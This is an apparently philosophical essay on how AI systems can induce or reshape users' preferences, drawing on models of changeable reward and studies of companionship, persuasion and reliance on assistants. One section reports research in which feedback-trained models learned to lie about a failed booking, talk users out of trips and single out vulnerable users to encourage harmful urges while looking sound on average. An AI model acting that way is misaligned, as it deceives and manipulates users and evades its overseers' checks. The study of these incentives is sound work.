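An AI system might bring about an induced preference, meaning a preference that another agent has produced in someone, in two quite different ways. One way is to narrow a person's options so that she adapts to what is left. Suppose a news app stops showing long investigations because few readers open them. A reader who used to like them no longer comes across any, and after a year she says that she doesn't care for them.

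Alternatively, the app might keep the investigations on its front page and directly change what she wants. It praises her taste whenever she reads celebrity gossip, shows her which of her friends have read the same story, and suggests another. In time she comes to prefer gossip, although she can still see the investigations and open one whenever she likes. Her preference is not adaptive in the strict sense, because it did not arise from an option that was closed or seemed closed to her.

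Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. According to *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986), it takes the available alternatives and people's preferences as given, and assumes that the preferences are causally independent of the alternatives. An app that hides investigations changes the alternatives and, through them, the preferences, while an app that promotes gossip can change the preferences without changing the alternatives.

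The difference affects both how the problem can be detected and how it can be remedied. Elster's test of whether a person is free to do otherwise would not detect a problem with the taste for gossip, since every article is one tap away. Restoring the investigations would show whether the first reader still wants them, but there is nothing to restore for the second reader.

The argument against attitude-based theories, though, applies to both cases in much the same way. Its later steps still apply if we change the first premise so that a person's attitudes shift because of someone's efforts rather than because options are closed to them. Dorsey would probably take this as support for his view that adaptation is a red herring, since the same worry arises without adaptation.

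### A model in which attitudes change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model for training AI systems. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. Developers look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

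The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function depend on a parameter θ, which stands for the person's "cognitive state": her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. The system's action at one step can change both the state of the world and θ at the next. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

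Once θ can change, adding up rewards requires a decision about whose evaluation to use. One possibility is to score each step by the attitudes the person has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + R<sub>θ₁</sub>(step 1) + R<sub>θ₂</sub>(step 2) + …

Another is initial reward, which scores every step by the attitudes she had at the start:

R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 1) + R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 2) + …

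These are close to Voorhoeve's two ways of judging Paul. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks roughly follows real-time reward, because each click reflects the user as she is when she clicks. Developers come closer to initial reward if they learn a user's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over a long interaction.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and inaction returns him to his "natural" state. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. Natural Bob appears to score inaction at +10 and influenced Bob at −100, based on a companion example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

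Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time reward, leaving him alone for *H* steps yields a total of 10*H*. Exposing him at every step yields −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps, for a total of 100(*H* − 2).

| Horizon | Never expose, real-time reward | Always expose, real-time reward | Always expose, initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | −200 |
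| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 5 steps | 50 | 300 | −500 |

The best policy leaves Bob alone when there are two steps, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist when there are three or more. Stopping halfway is no better, because once influenced, Bob gives inaction a reward of −100. The content is the same at every horizon, but a longer horizon leaves more time to make up the initial loss. Under initial reward, the best policy is instead never to expose him, which earns 20, 30 or 50, while exposing him always loses points.

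Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person. Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system with a horizon of one step has an incentive to use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

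The numbers for Bob are comparable only if 100 points mean the same to both versions of him, which is questionable. Suppose we set the best result at each step to 1 and the worst to 0 for each version, roughly as Voorhoeve does with Paul's lives. Leaving Bob alone then scores *H*. Always exposing him scores 0 at the first step and 1 at every later one, or *H* − 1, so converting him never scores higher. It does on the original numbers because the influenced Bob is so much keener on conspiracy theories than the natural Bob is on being left alone. Defenders of preference satisfaction theories may reject the original scale, which limits what the example shows about those theories. But if the developers of a real system count clicks or minutes, an enthusiast produces more of them, so the system can still score higher by replacing mild wants with strong ones.

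Carroll and colleagues consider a related defence of real-time reward. A defender might say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist would really be terrible for Bob, the natural Bob should score it much lower than −100, and lower still for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's forever.

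Bob is also an easy case for anyone who counts only informed preferences. In the model, θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, and Bob, who enjoys conspiracy theories, presumably believes some that are false. We can discount his approval for the same reason we discount the allergic man's wish to eat cherry pie. Carroll and colleagues mention that outcomes could be scored as the person would evaluate them with correct beliefs. A system that changed what someone wants without telling her anything false would be a harder case for attitude-based theories.

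### Locking in what the user began with

Initial reward protected Bob because he initially disliked conspiracy theories. Suppose instead that he is already a believer, perhaps because of another website, when he first uses the system. Exposure now scores +100 under his initial attitudes, so the highest-scoring policy exposes him at every step. If he happens to return to his natural state and wants the system to stop, that policy converts him back, because his initial attitudes still determine the score. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

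Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months would help developers avoid this problem only if he were free to change his mind in between. If the system has kept him a believer all that time, he will still want conspiracy theories when the developers ask.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If developers train the chatbot on the preferences he has at that point, it may encourage those habits even if he would later have questioned them. The same could happen to someone who has adapted to deprivation. If Jayamma had consulted an assistant after decades at the kiln, her initial attitudes would have included whatever she had learned to accept from her work and upbringing. An assistant evaluated by initial reward would have received no credit for awakening new ambitions in her, and might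 have scored better by discouraging them. Using initial reward guards against the system's influence on her attitudes but preserves the effects of all earlier influences.

Judging outcomes by a user's initial attitudes also doesn't always prevent the system from changing those attitudes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he is living it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Because his initial attitudes favour poetry, the best policy under initial reward is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, even though by then he rates each further step at −10.

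Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including these two, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or tends to recommend doing very little.

### Why the numbers do not settle which changes are good

In a companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at +100 and even approves of nudges given when she is tired. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, but many people who object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be glad if the trainer got Diana off the sofa. Others would call that paternalistic. A rule based only on the states, the scores and how they change must treat the two cases alike.

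This resembles Nussbaum's point about the educational videos, since two film-makers could use the same techniques, one to teach confidence and the other to teach submission. As with the films, though, part of the answer may be that the description is incomplete. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description of Bob and Diana might distinguish them, but expect that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice.

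The model has no direct way to represent meta-preferences. A person in it can evaluate an exposure or a nudge, but not the move from one set of attitudes to another. Diana may have decided on Sunday, when she was rested, that she wanted someone to push her during the week, whereas Bob never wanted anyone to convert him. A preference theorist could use this difference without claiming that exercise is good for people regardless of what they want. But Zinke's procedure for Ann shows that a capable system could change the meta-preference first.

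Another omission is how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow some changes in a person's moral preferences and ignore others, and that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a change to tell them apart. The later answer seems the better guide if someone changed her mind because she had thought harder, but the earlier one may be better if she had stopped considering some of the information. This advice is sensible for clear cases, but it relies on a view about which mechanisms produce changes that should be followed, and philosophers have had trouble stating such a view for sour grapes.

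Later work on the model still needs such a view. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) counts it as an alignment failure when a system earns rewards for acting against a user's true preferences. To apply this to Diana, we must decide whether her true preferences are the tired ones or the energetic ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and concludes that alignment is underdetermined until we say which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

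### A constructed example: cooking or takeaway

This invented example involves no false beliefs. A user asks an assistant to help her learn to cook. She values learning to cook at 8 and having a good takeaway at 3. The assistant's lessons work half the time, so their expected value is 0.5 × 8 = 4. The assistant could also persuade her that takeaway suits her better. It would say only true things, such as that many beginners give up and that an excellent Thai restaurant delivers to her street, and it would keep offering the lessons. Afterwards she would value takeaway at 7 and cooking at 2.

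| What the assistant does | Judged by her attitudes at the time | Judged by her initial attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her to cook | 4 | 4 |
| Orders takeaway without persuading her | 3 | 3 |
| Persuades her, then orders takeaway | 7 | 3 |

Persuading the user scores highest if developers judge the assistant by her attitudes when she gets her dinner, but teaching her scores highest if they use her initial attitudes. After being persuaded, she would be content and might thank the assistant. She also has all the facts, so a theorist who counts informed preferences has no obvious error to correct.

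Scoring the assistant by her initial attitudes protects her wish to cook only because the lessons are fairly likely to work. If the lessons worked a quarter of the time, their expected value would fall to 2, and takeaway, at 3, would be the best option by her initial attitudes. The assistant would then score 3 whether or not it talked her out of wanting to cook, so it would have no reason based on the score to leave that wish alone.

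Now suppose that she changes her mind without anyone persuading her. She has a baby, loses interest in cooking, and comes to value it at 2 and takeaway at 7. Lessons are worth 1 and takeaway 7 by her current attitudes. But lessons are still worth 4 and takeaway 3 by her initial attitudes, so by that standard the assistant should keep trying to teach her. The score doesn't depend on whether the assistant caused the change or she arrived at it herself.

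Fehige's view does not protect her either, although it gives the assistant no credit for creating a taste for Thai food. Suppose each unmet want lowers her score and each satisfied want adds nothing. Teaching her always leaves the wish for takeaway unmet and leaves the wish to cook unmet half the time, for an expected score of −3 − 4 = −7. Takeaway without persuasion scores −8. Persuasion followed by takeaway scores best, at −2, because only a faint wish to cook is left unmet.

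The assistant could do equally well on this scoring by hiding the lessons until she gave up on cooking. If cooking fell to 2 and takeaway stayed at 3, ordering takeaway would again score −2. Scoring by her attitudes at the time, with credit for satisfied wants, would give this tactic only 3, compared with 4 for teaching her. A company that counts complaints may therefore end up with a system that removes wants. Counting satisfaction gives a company more reason to create new ones.

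The user might also initially mind losing her ambition to cook. Suppose this counts for 5 points against persuading her. Persuading her then scores 3 − 5 = −2 by her initial attitudes, which is clearly worse than ordering the takeaway without comment. But if the persuasion also stops her minding the loss, it still scores 7 by the attitudes she then has.

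## Evidence that AI systems change what users want

The cooking example is imaginary, but several recent studies have looked at whether real AI systems change what people think or want. To interpret them, we need to know how much people's answers change when no AI system is trying to influence them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* gives a rough idea of how much people's answers vary when they face the same moral choice repeatedly. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Six of these choices came up twice in every session, and the main results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so more often when they found the choice hard and when they took more features of the patients into account. Some participants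 also came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices alone cannot show whether this was because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them.

A before-and-after comparison of a chatbot's users could therefore mislead. In a hypothetical study, 20 of 100 people change their answer after two weeks of talking to a chatbot, but 15 would have changed it anyway, so the chatbot accounts for only about 5 of the changes. Researchers need a comparison group to estimate how many would have changed without the chatbot. They cannot subtract 6% to 20% from the results of other studies, because those figures are about choices between strangers, not what people want for themselves.

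### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

The best evidence on whether AI systems change what users want comes from two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend.

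A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers *v* that they could add to the model's internal state *h* at one stage of its processing:

*h* + λ*v*

A positive λ makes the model warmer, so that it jokes, expresses simulated emotion, talks about itself and shows an interest in the user. A negative λ makes it cold and formal. The five versions had λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly or distant because users can get a model to drop such instructions. In simulated tests, requests for a different style barely affected the steered model.

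In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose which version each person used, whether the person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

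Kirk and colleagues wanted to separate liking from wanting, because research on addiction suggests that people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less. They measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over. They also asked participants before and after the four weeks how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future.

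The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. All the questions used scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average difference, friendlier minus colder | What happened over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Little change in the difference |
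| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with friendlier ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with friendlier ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

People found the friendlier versions a little less engaging with each session and gradually came to like the colder ones more. But the sadness they felt at the end of each week grew, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. A single session with a friendlier version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter.

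The researchers also looked at each person's own trend and found that about 23% of participants liked the AI less over time while wanting it more. These participants included users of all five versions, so the AI's friendliness cannot explain the whole pattern. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendlier version instead of a colder one. The estimate rises to one for every 11 when the comparison is between people who discussed personal matters with a friendlier version and people who discussed policy with a colder one. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone who came to find the AI tedious.

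Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a friendliness of around λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the friendliest version. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 behaved roughly like the steered model at λ = 0.28, so making it somewhat friendlier would have moved it closer to the peak.

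None of this made people measurably better off. Users felt slightly more cheerful just after talking to a friendlier version, but this effect faded over the month. Users of the friendlier and colder versions ended up with almost the same scores on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a small average benefit or harm is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

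A theorist who measures benefit by satisfied wants could answer that these questionnaires do not measure benefit. If people want AI companionship more and can have as much as they like, they have more satisfied wants. This is close to Parfit's case of the addictive drug, except that his drug gave no pleasure and most of these users enjoyed the conversations.

### Why this is not sour grapes

In Elster's account, people come to think less of something because they cannot have it. Here the researchers gave people something new without taking any options away. A lonely participant might have turned to the AI because she had nobody else to talk to, which would be closer to adaptation. But the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the AI, so loneliness cannot explain why the friendlier versions had a larger effect.

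In the last week, Kirk and colleagues' participants also showed the opposite of sour grapes. They knew their conversations were about to end and felt sadder about it than before, whereas people in the phone-ban experiments minded losing a freedom less once they thought the loss was certain. The increased interest in AI companionship is therefore better described as an induced preference.

These self-reports may not be preferences. Feeling sad that something is over is an emotion, and saying that one will probably use AI for company is a prediction. Baber would want to know what people would choose. The trial included one choice that required giving something up. At the end, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers did not randomly assign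 people to the two trials. But the friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The evidence for a changed desire therefore rests mostly on what people said about themselves.

The friendlier versions also changed people's beliefs. Their users rated the AI about 14 points closer to a friend than users of the colder versions did, on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", although people on average still saw it as more like a tool. They were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, though most participants still doubted it. If someone wants to talk to an AI because she wrongly thinks it cares about her, a theorist who counts only informed preferences can discount that want. The trial does not show how many people's interest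 depended on such beliefs.

The researchers fixed each version of the model in advance, so it did not learn from its users, and nobody rewarded it for making them want more. But developers often train models on people's ratings of short interactions, and in this trial the friendlier versions had their biggest advantage in the first session. The main measures did not include a question about whether users approved of the change in what they wanted. Of the users, 93% said they had enjoyed taking part, but someone can enjoy a study without being glad that it left her wanting more company from a machine.

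### Writing assistants and political chatbots

Researchers have studied changes in opinion in much larger groups. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education, some with an autocomplete tool set up to favour testing. Afterwards, those who used the tool were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. This was true even of the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

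In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. The views of people who used a biased tool shifted towards its position, while those of the comparison group did not shift, so the ordinary drift of opinions over time cannot explain the result.

Most participants denied that the tool had influenced them, and about three quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Colburn calls an influence covert if it would stop working if people discovered it. People did not notice the tool's influence, but it may not be covert in this sense. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and this did not reduce the shift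 in either group's opinions. The influence may persist even after people discover it, or people may have accepted that the tool was biased without accepting that it had changed their own minds.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how such a tool might work. People writing with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the assistant's. If that is right, even a writer who rejects every suggestion has spent her time thinking about the assistant's points rather than her own. Williams-Ceci's experiments could not establish whether this was the cause.

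People may also let an AI system speak for them without changing their minds. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave an AI model their opinions on political proposals, and the model wrote a paragraph expressing each opinion. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Some paragraphs were no doubt accurate, and some people may not have bothered to correct the others. The result shows a habit of accepting AI-written text, at least within an experiment, but doesn't show what anyone wants.

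The writing experiments did not test whether the new opinions last, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for chatbots. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. In most of these conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model tried to persuade them of a position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

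In some of the experiments, the researchers used over 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but less than 1 point to that of leading commercial ones. Developers could use similar methods to select replies that change what users want, if they could measure that change.

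Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Some of the new opinions may therefore have been based on false information, and a defender of informed preferences need not count any that were.

A person's opinion about fracking or the death penalty may express her values, but it can also change because she has a new belief about what a policy would do. Neither Williams-Ceci's experiments nor Hackenburg's show whether participants' values changed or only their beliefs about the policies' effects. They also don't show whether participants would have approved of the change if they had understood what caused it.

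### Models that learned to influence simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small language models to get more thumbs-up ratings and fewer thumbs-down. Any reward for influencing users therefore came from the users' own approval. Other language models played the users, so the results show what an AI system can learn to do, but can't show that a human being changed.

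In one task, an AI assistant learned to do something close to creating sour grapes on purpose. A simulated user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to go, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in such weather. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and relied more on discouraging users from taking the trip.

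The option really is unavailable here, as it is for the fox. But only the fox benefits from its change of mind, whereas the assistant gets a better rating if the user loses interest in the option. This is the same incentive as in the cooking example.

In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and some gave it good ratings when it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character, and encouraged their urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not detect it.

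The users' approval is not evidence that the influence was good for them, because the researchers trained the model to obtain that approval. The simulation assumes that some people would reward such behaviour. This seems plausible for a few users, and a few were enough because the model could target them.

### Users who hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied AI use outside experiments by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used other AI models to classify the conversations, so nobody had to read them, and looked for three kinds of risk: that a user would form false beliefs, let the assistant make her value judgements, or let it take over decisions that ought to express her values.

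Each kind of risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Some users asked the assistant whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was abusive, and accepted its judgment. Others asked it to write their messages to a partner and apparently sent them word for word.

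Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that these risks had materialized. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that the assistant wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in that week's conversations of a user adopting value judgements that were not her own.

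The researchers were unlikely to find many cases, because their method mostly relies on users who come back and express regret. Someone who had adopted the assistant's values and was happy with them would have no regret to express. Her conversation would look the same as that of a user who had always held those values, just as Jayamma's silence could not show whether she had ever wanted more. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person's values from one month to the next. They found a pattern of deferring to the assistant, and some false beliefs and regretted actions, but it would take a longer record to show whether deferring had become a lasting habit.

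Users' approval depended on when they gave it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The rate was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave thumbs-up ratings more often than average, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

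It is unclear whether training rewarded the assistant for any of this. Developers often score replies with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how often this happened.

### Whether AI has changed what people value

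None of these studies shows a lasting change in what people value. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for a month, but measured political opinions. Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring wants, but in the main trial they took their last measurements at the end of the four weeks, when people had only just stopped using the AI. Someone may miss a daily routine for a few days and then forget about it.

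A longer trial could test whether a preference for AI companionship outlasts the contact that produced it. Researchers could let people use a friendlier or colder AI for several months, take it away for half a year, and then offer everyone a choice between a free subscription to an AI companion and something else of the same price, such as an evening class. If those who had used the friendlier version chose the subscription more often, their preference would have lasted. This would not show that their values had changed, since people can keep choosing something they think unimportant. The researchers would also have to ask what place people wanted AI companionship to have in their lives.

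They should ask this before the trial as well as after it. Suppose a woman says at the start that she would hate to depend on a machine for company, and a year later says she is glad she does. Her later approval might reflect what she has learned about AI companions, or the AI might have changed her standards along with her wants. Pettigrew's example of the man who comes to prefer being someone who prefers women raises the same doubt. The trial could establish that both answers were sincere, but not which one an AI system should follow.

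## Standards of benefit an AI system could use when it can shape attitudes

Developers who train an AI assistant have to decide what counts as helping its users. Each philosophical position on benefit suggests a way of scoring the assistant, and we can test these on three versions of the user in the cooking example:

- **The learner** is the original user, who asks for lessons that work half the time. She values cooking at 8 and takeaway at 3, and truthful persuasion would change these to 2 and 7.
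- **The new mother** began with the same wants as the learner, but lost interest in cooking without anyone persuading her. She now values cooking at 2 and takeaway at 7.
- **The regular** has always valued cooking at 2 and takeaway at 7. With some encouragement she would come to value cooking at 8 and takeaway at 3.

Most people would want the assistant to teach the learner and leave the new mother in peace. They would probably disagree about the regular. The table shows what an assistant would do if developers scored it by each standard.

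| Standard | The learner | The new mother | The regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time | Talks her out of cooking | Orders takeaway | Orders takeaway |
| Initial preferences | Teaches her | Keeps trying to teach her | Orders takeaway |
| Informed preferences | Depends on which informed preference counts | Orders takeaway | Depends on which informed preference counts |
| Reflective endorsement, judged afterwards | May talk her out of cooking | Orders takeaway | May encourage her or leave her alone |
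| Capabilities | Teaches her | Orders takeaway, keeps lessons available | Encourages her to learn |

### Satisfaction at the time and initial preferences

Scoring the assistant by satisfaction rewards any influence that makes people easier to satisfy and discourages influence that makes them harder to satisfy, however much they gain from it. If the assistant encouraged the regular, lessons would be worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to her, compared with the 7 she gets from takeaway now. The same reasoning would have counted against the programme that made the women of Andhra Pradesh discontented. Developers must also decide in advance how to measure satisfaction and for how long. If they waited to measure it until the regular could cook, she might score 8.

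If benefit is judged by the learner's initial preferences, the assistant gains nothing by changing the learner's mind, but developers have to choose the date on which preferences count as initial. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The earlier instruction seems the better guide if she is merely hungry, but the later one seems better if she has recovered or reconsidered how she wants to live. A rule that always follows the earlier instruction cannot distinguish these cases.

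*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a milder version of the problem, in which the assistant does update its picture of the user, but slowly. Let *V* be what she now values and *M* the assistant's model of it. At each step the model moves part of the way towards her, and she moves part of the way towards the model:

new *M* = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

new *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*)

Other influences on her, such as friends and experience, are left out here. Suppose the new mother's interest in cooking has just fallen from 8 to 2, while the assistant's model still has it at 8. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the model falls to 7.4, but her interest rises to 3.8. She has moved towards her old self three times as far as the assistant has moved towards her new one. (The numbers are invented.)

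In the same model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, even if those shared values no longer fit the world around them. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is good for someone. The researchers conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. But they define utility by how well a person's values fit her social environment, so someone who had fully adapted to an unjust workplace would score well. They do say they are making no ethical claims and that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary.

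### Informed preferences and the choice of facts

Developers could instead aim at what a user would want if she were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but it gives no guidance when their new values are no better informed than their old ones. The paper cites Sen and Nussbaum's cases of adaptation to oppressive conditions as examples.

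The learner has the relevant facts both before and after the assistant persuades her, so developers still have to decide which of her informed preferences to follow. The assistant can also choose which facts to give her. Suppose 60% of beginners quit within a month and nearly all the others are glad they continued. If the assistant mentions only the beginners who quit, it has still told her something true and relevant. Developers could require it to mention both facts, but they would have to specify what counts as relevant for every topic people discuss with it.

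This standard can also block changes that come from practice. The regular might need to cook for three months before she enjoyed it, and perhaps no description of those months would make her want to start.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) object in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the usual requirements of full information, plenty of time and no pressure are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A developer who follows only the learner's calm judgement may be ignoring the learner's own view of when she judges best.

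### Reflection the assistant has already influenced

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* proposes several limits on how an AI system may change people. One is reflective endorsement, which they judge by the person's preferences at the end of the period. The system passes if the person, looking back, would not much prefer that things had gone differently.

If the assistant talks the learner out of cooking, she will end up loving takeaway and have no complaint. If it teaches her and the lessons fail, she may regret weeks of burnt dinners. The requirement can therefore favour changing her mind over giving her what she asked for. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could instead require endorsement over a longer period. A period that included the day she asked for lessons would protect her, but it might also block changes that people welcome only afterwards.

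The assistant can influence the reflection itself. A user who thinks things over by talking to it will consider whatever it brings up, and even if she reflects alone, it may already have changed the standards she uses. Developers could record in advance which changes she would approve of, but that would again hold people to old views. They could also ask her after a month without the assistant, but that would remove only the influence that wears off by then.

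### Capabilities

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes judging an AI system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. One of Ruan's reasons is that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

Unlike with the attitude-based standards, the assistant cannot improve this score by making takeaway more attractive, because that would not make the learner any better at cooking. However, if developers measure capability by asking users whether they could cook if they wanted to, persuasion may change the answers. And if a community draws up its list of capabilities through discussion, an assistant that most members use could influence the list.

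Developers also have to settle many questions before they can measure anything. Ruan's own list includes whose capabilities count, which capabilities count, over what period, against what baseline, how to weigh gains to different people, and who may legitimately decide all this.

The standard rewards influence that leaves people more capable, which may include pressure. Nussbaum would say that offering lessons to the regular is enough, since the goal is capability rather than functioning. But an assistant that gets credit only when the regular can cook has to get her to attend the lessons. The standard could also discourage someone from letting a skill on the list lapse in favor of something that isn't on it. It doesn't clearly forbid talking the learner out of cooking, since the lessons are still available to her. To forbid that, the list would need to include something like making one's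 own plans.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI system, using several small examples, including those of Bob, Diana and Derek. The table gives the best policy under each rule, assuming that Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, Diana is still tired, Derek still longs to be a poet, and there is enough time for influence to produce a net gain.

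| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Exposes Bob and nudges Diana? | Makes Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each step without the system | No | Yes |
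| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave the course of their attitudes unchanged | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One that the developers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | No | No |

Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can then get high ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Final reward gives the system an incentive to manipulate Bob even if there is only one step.

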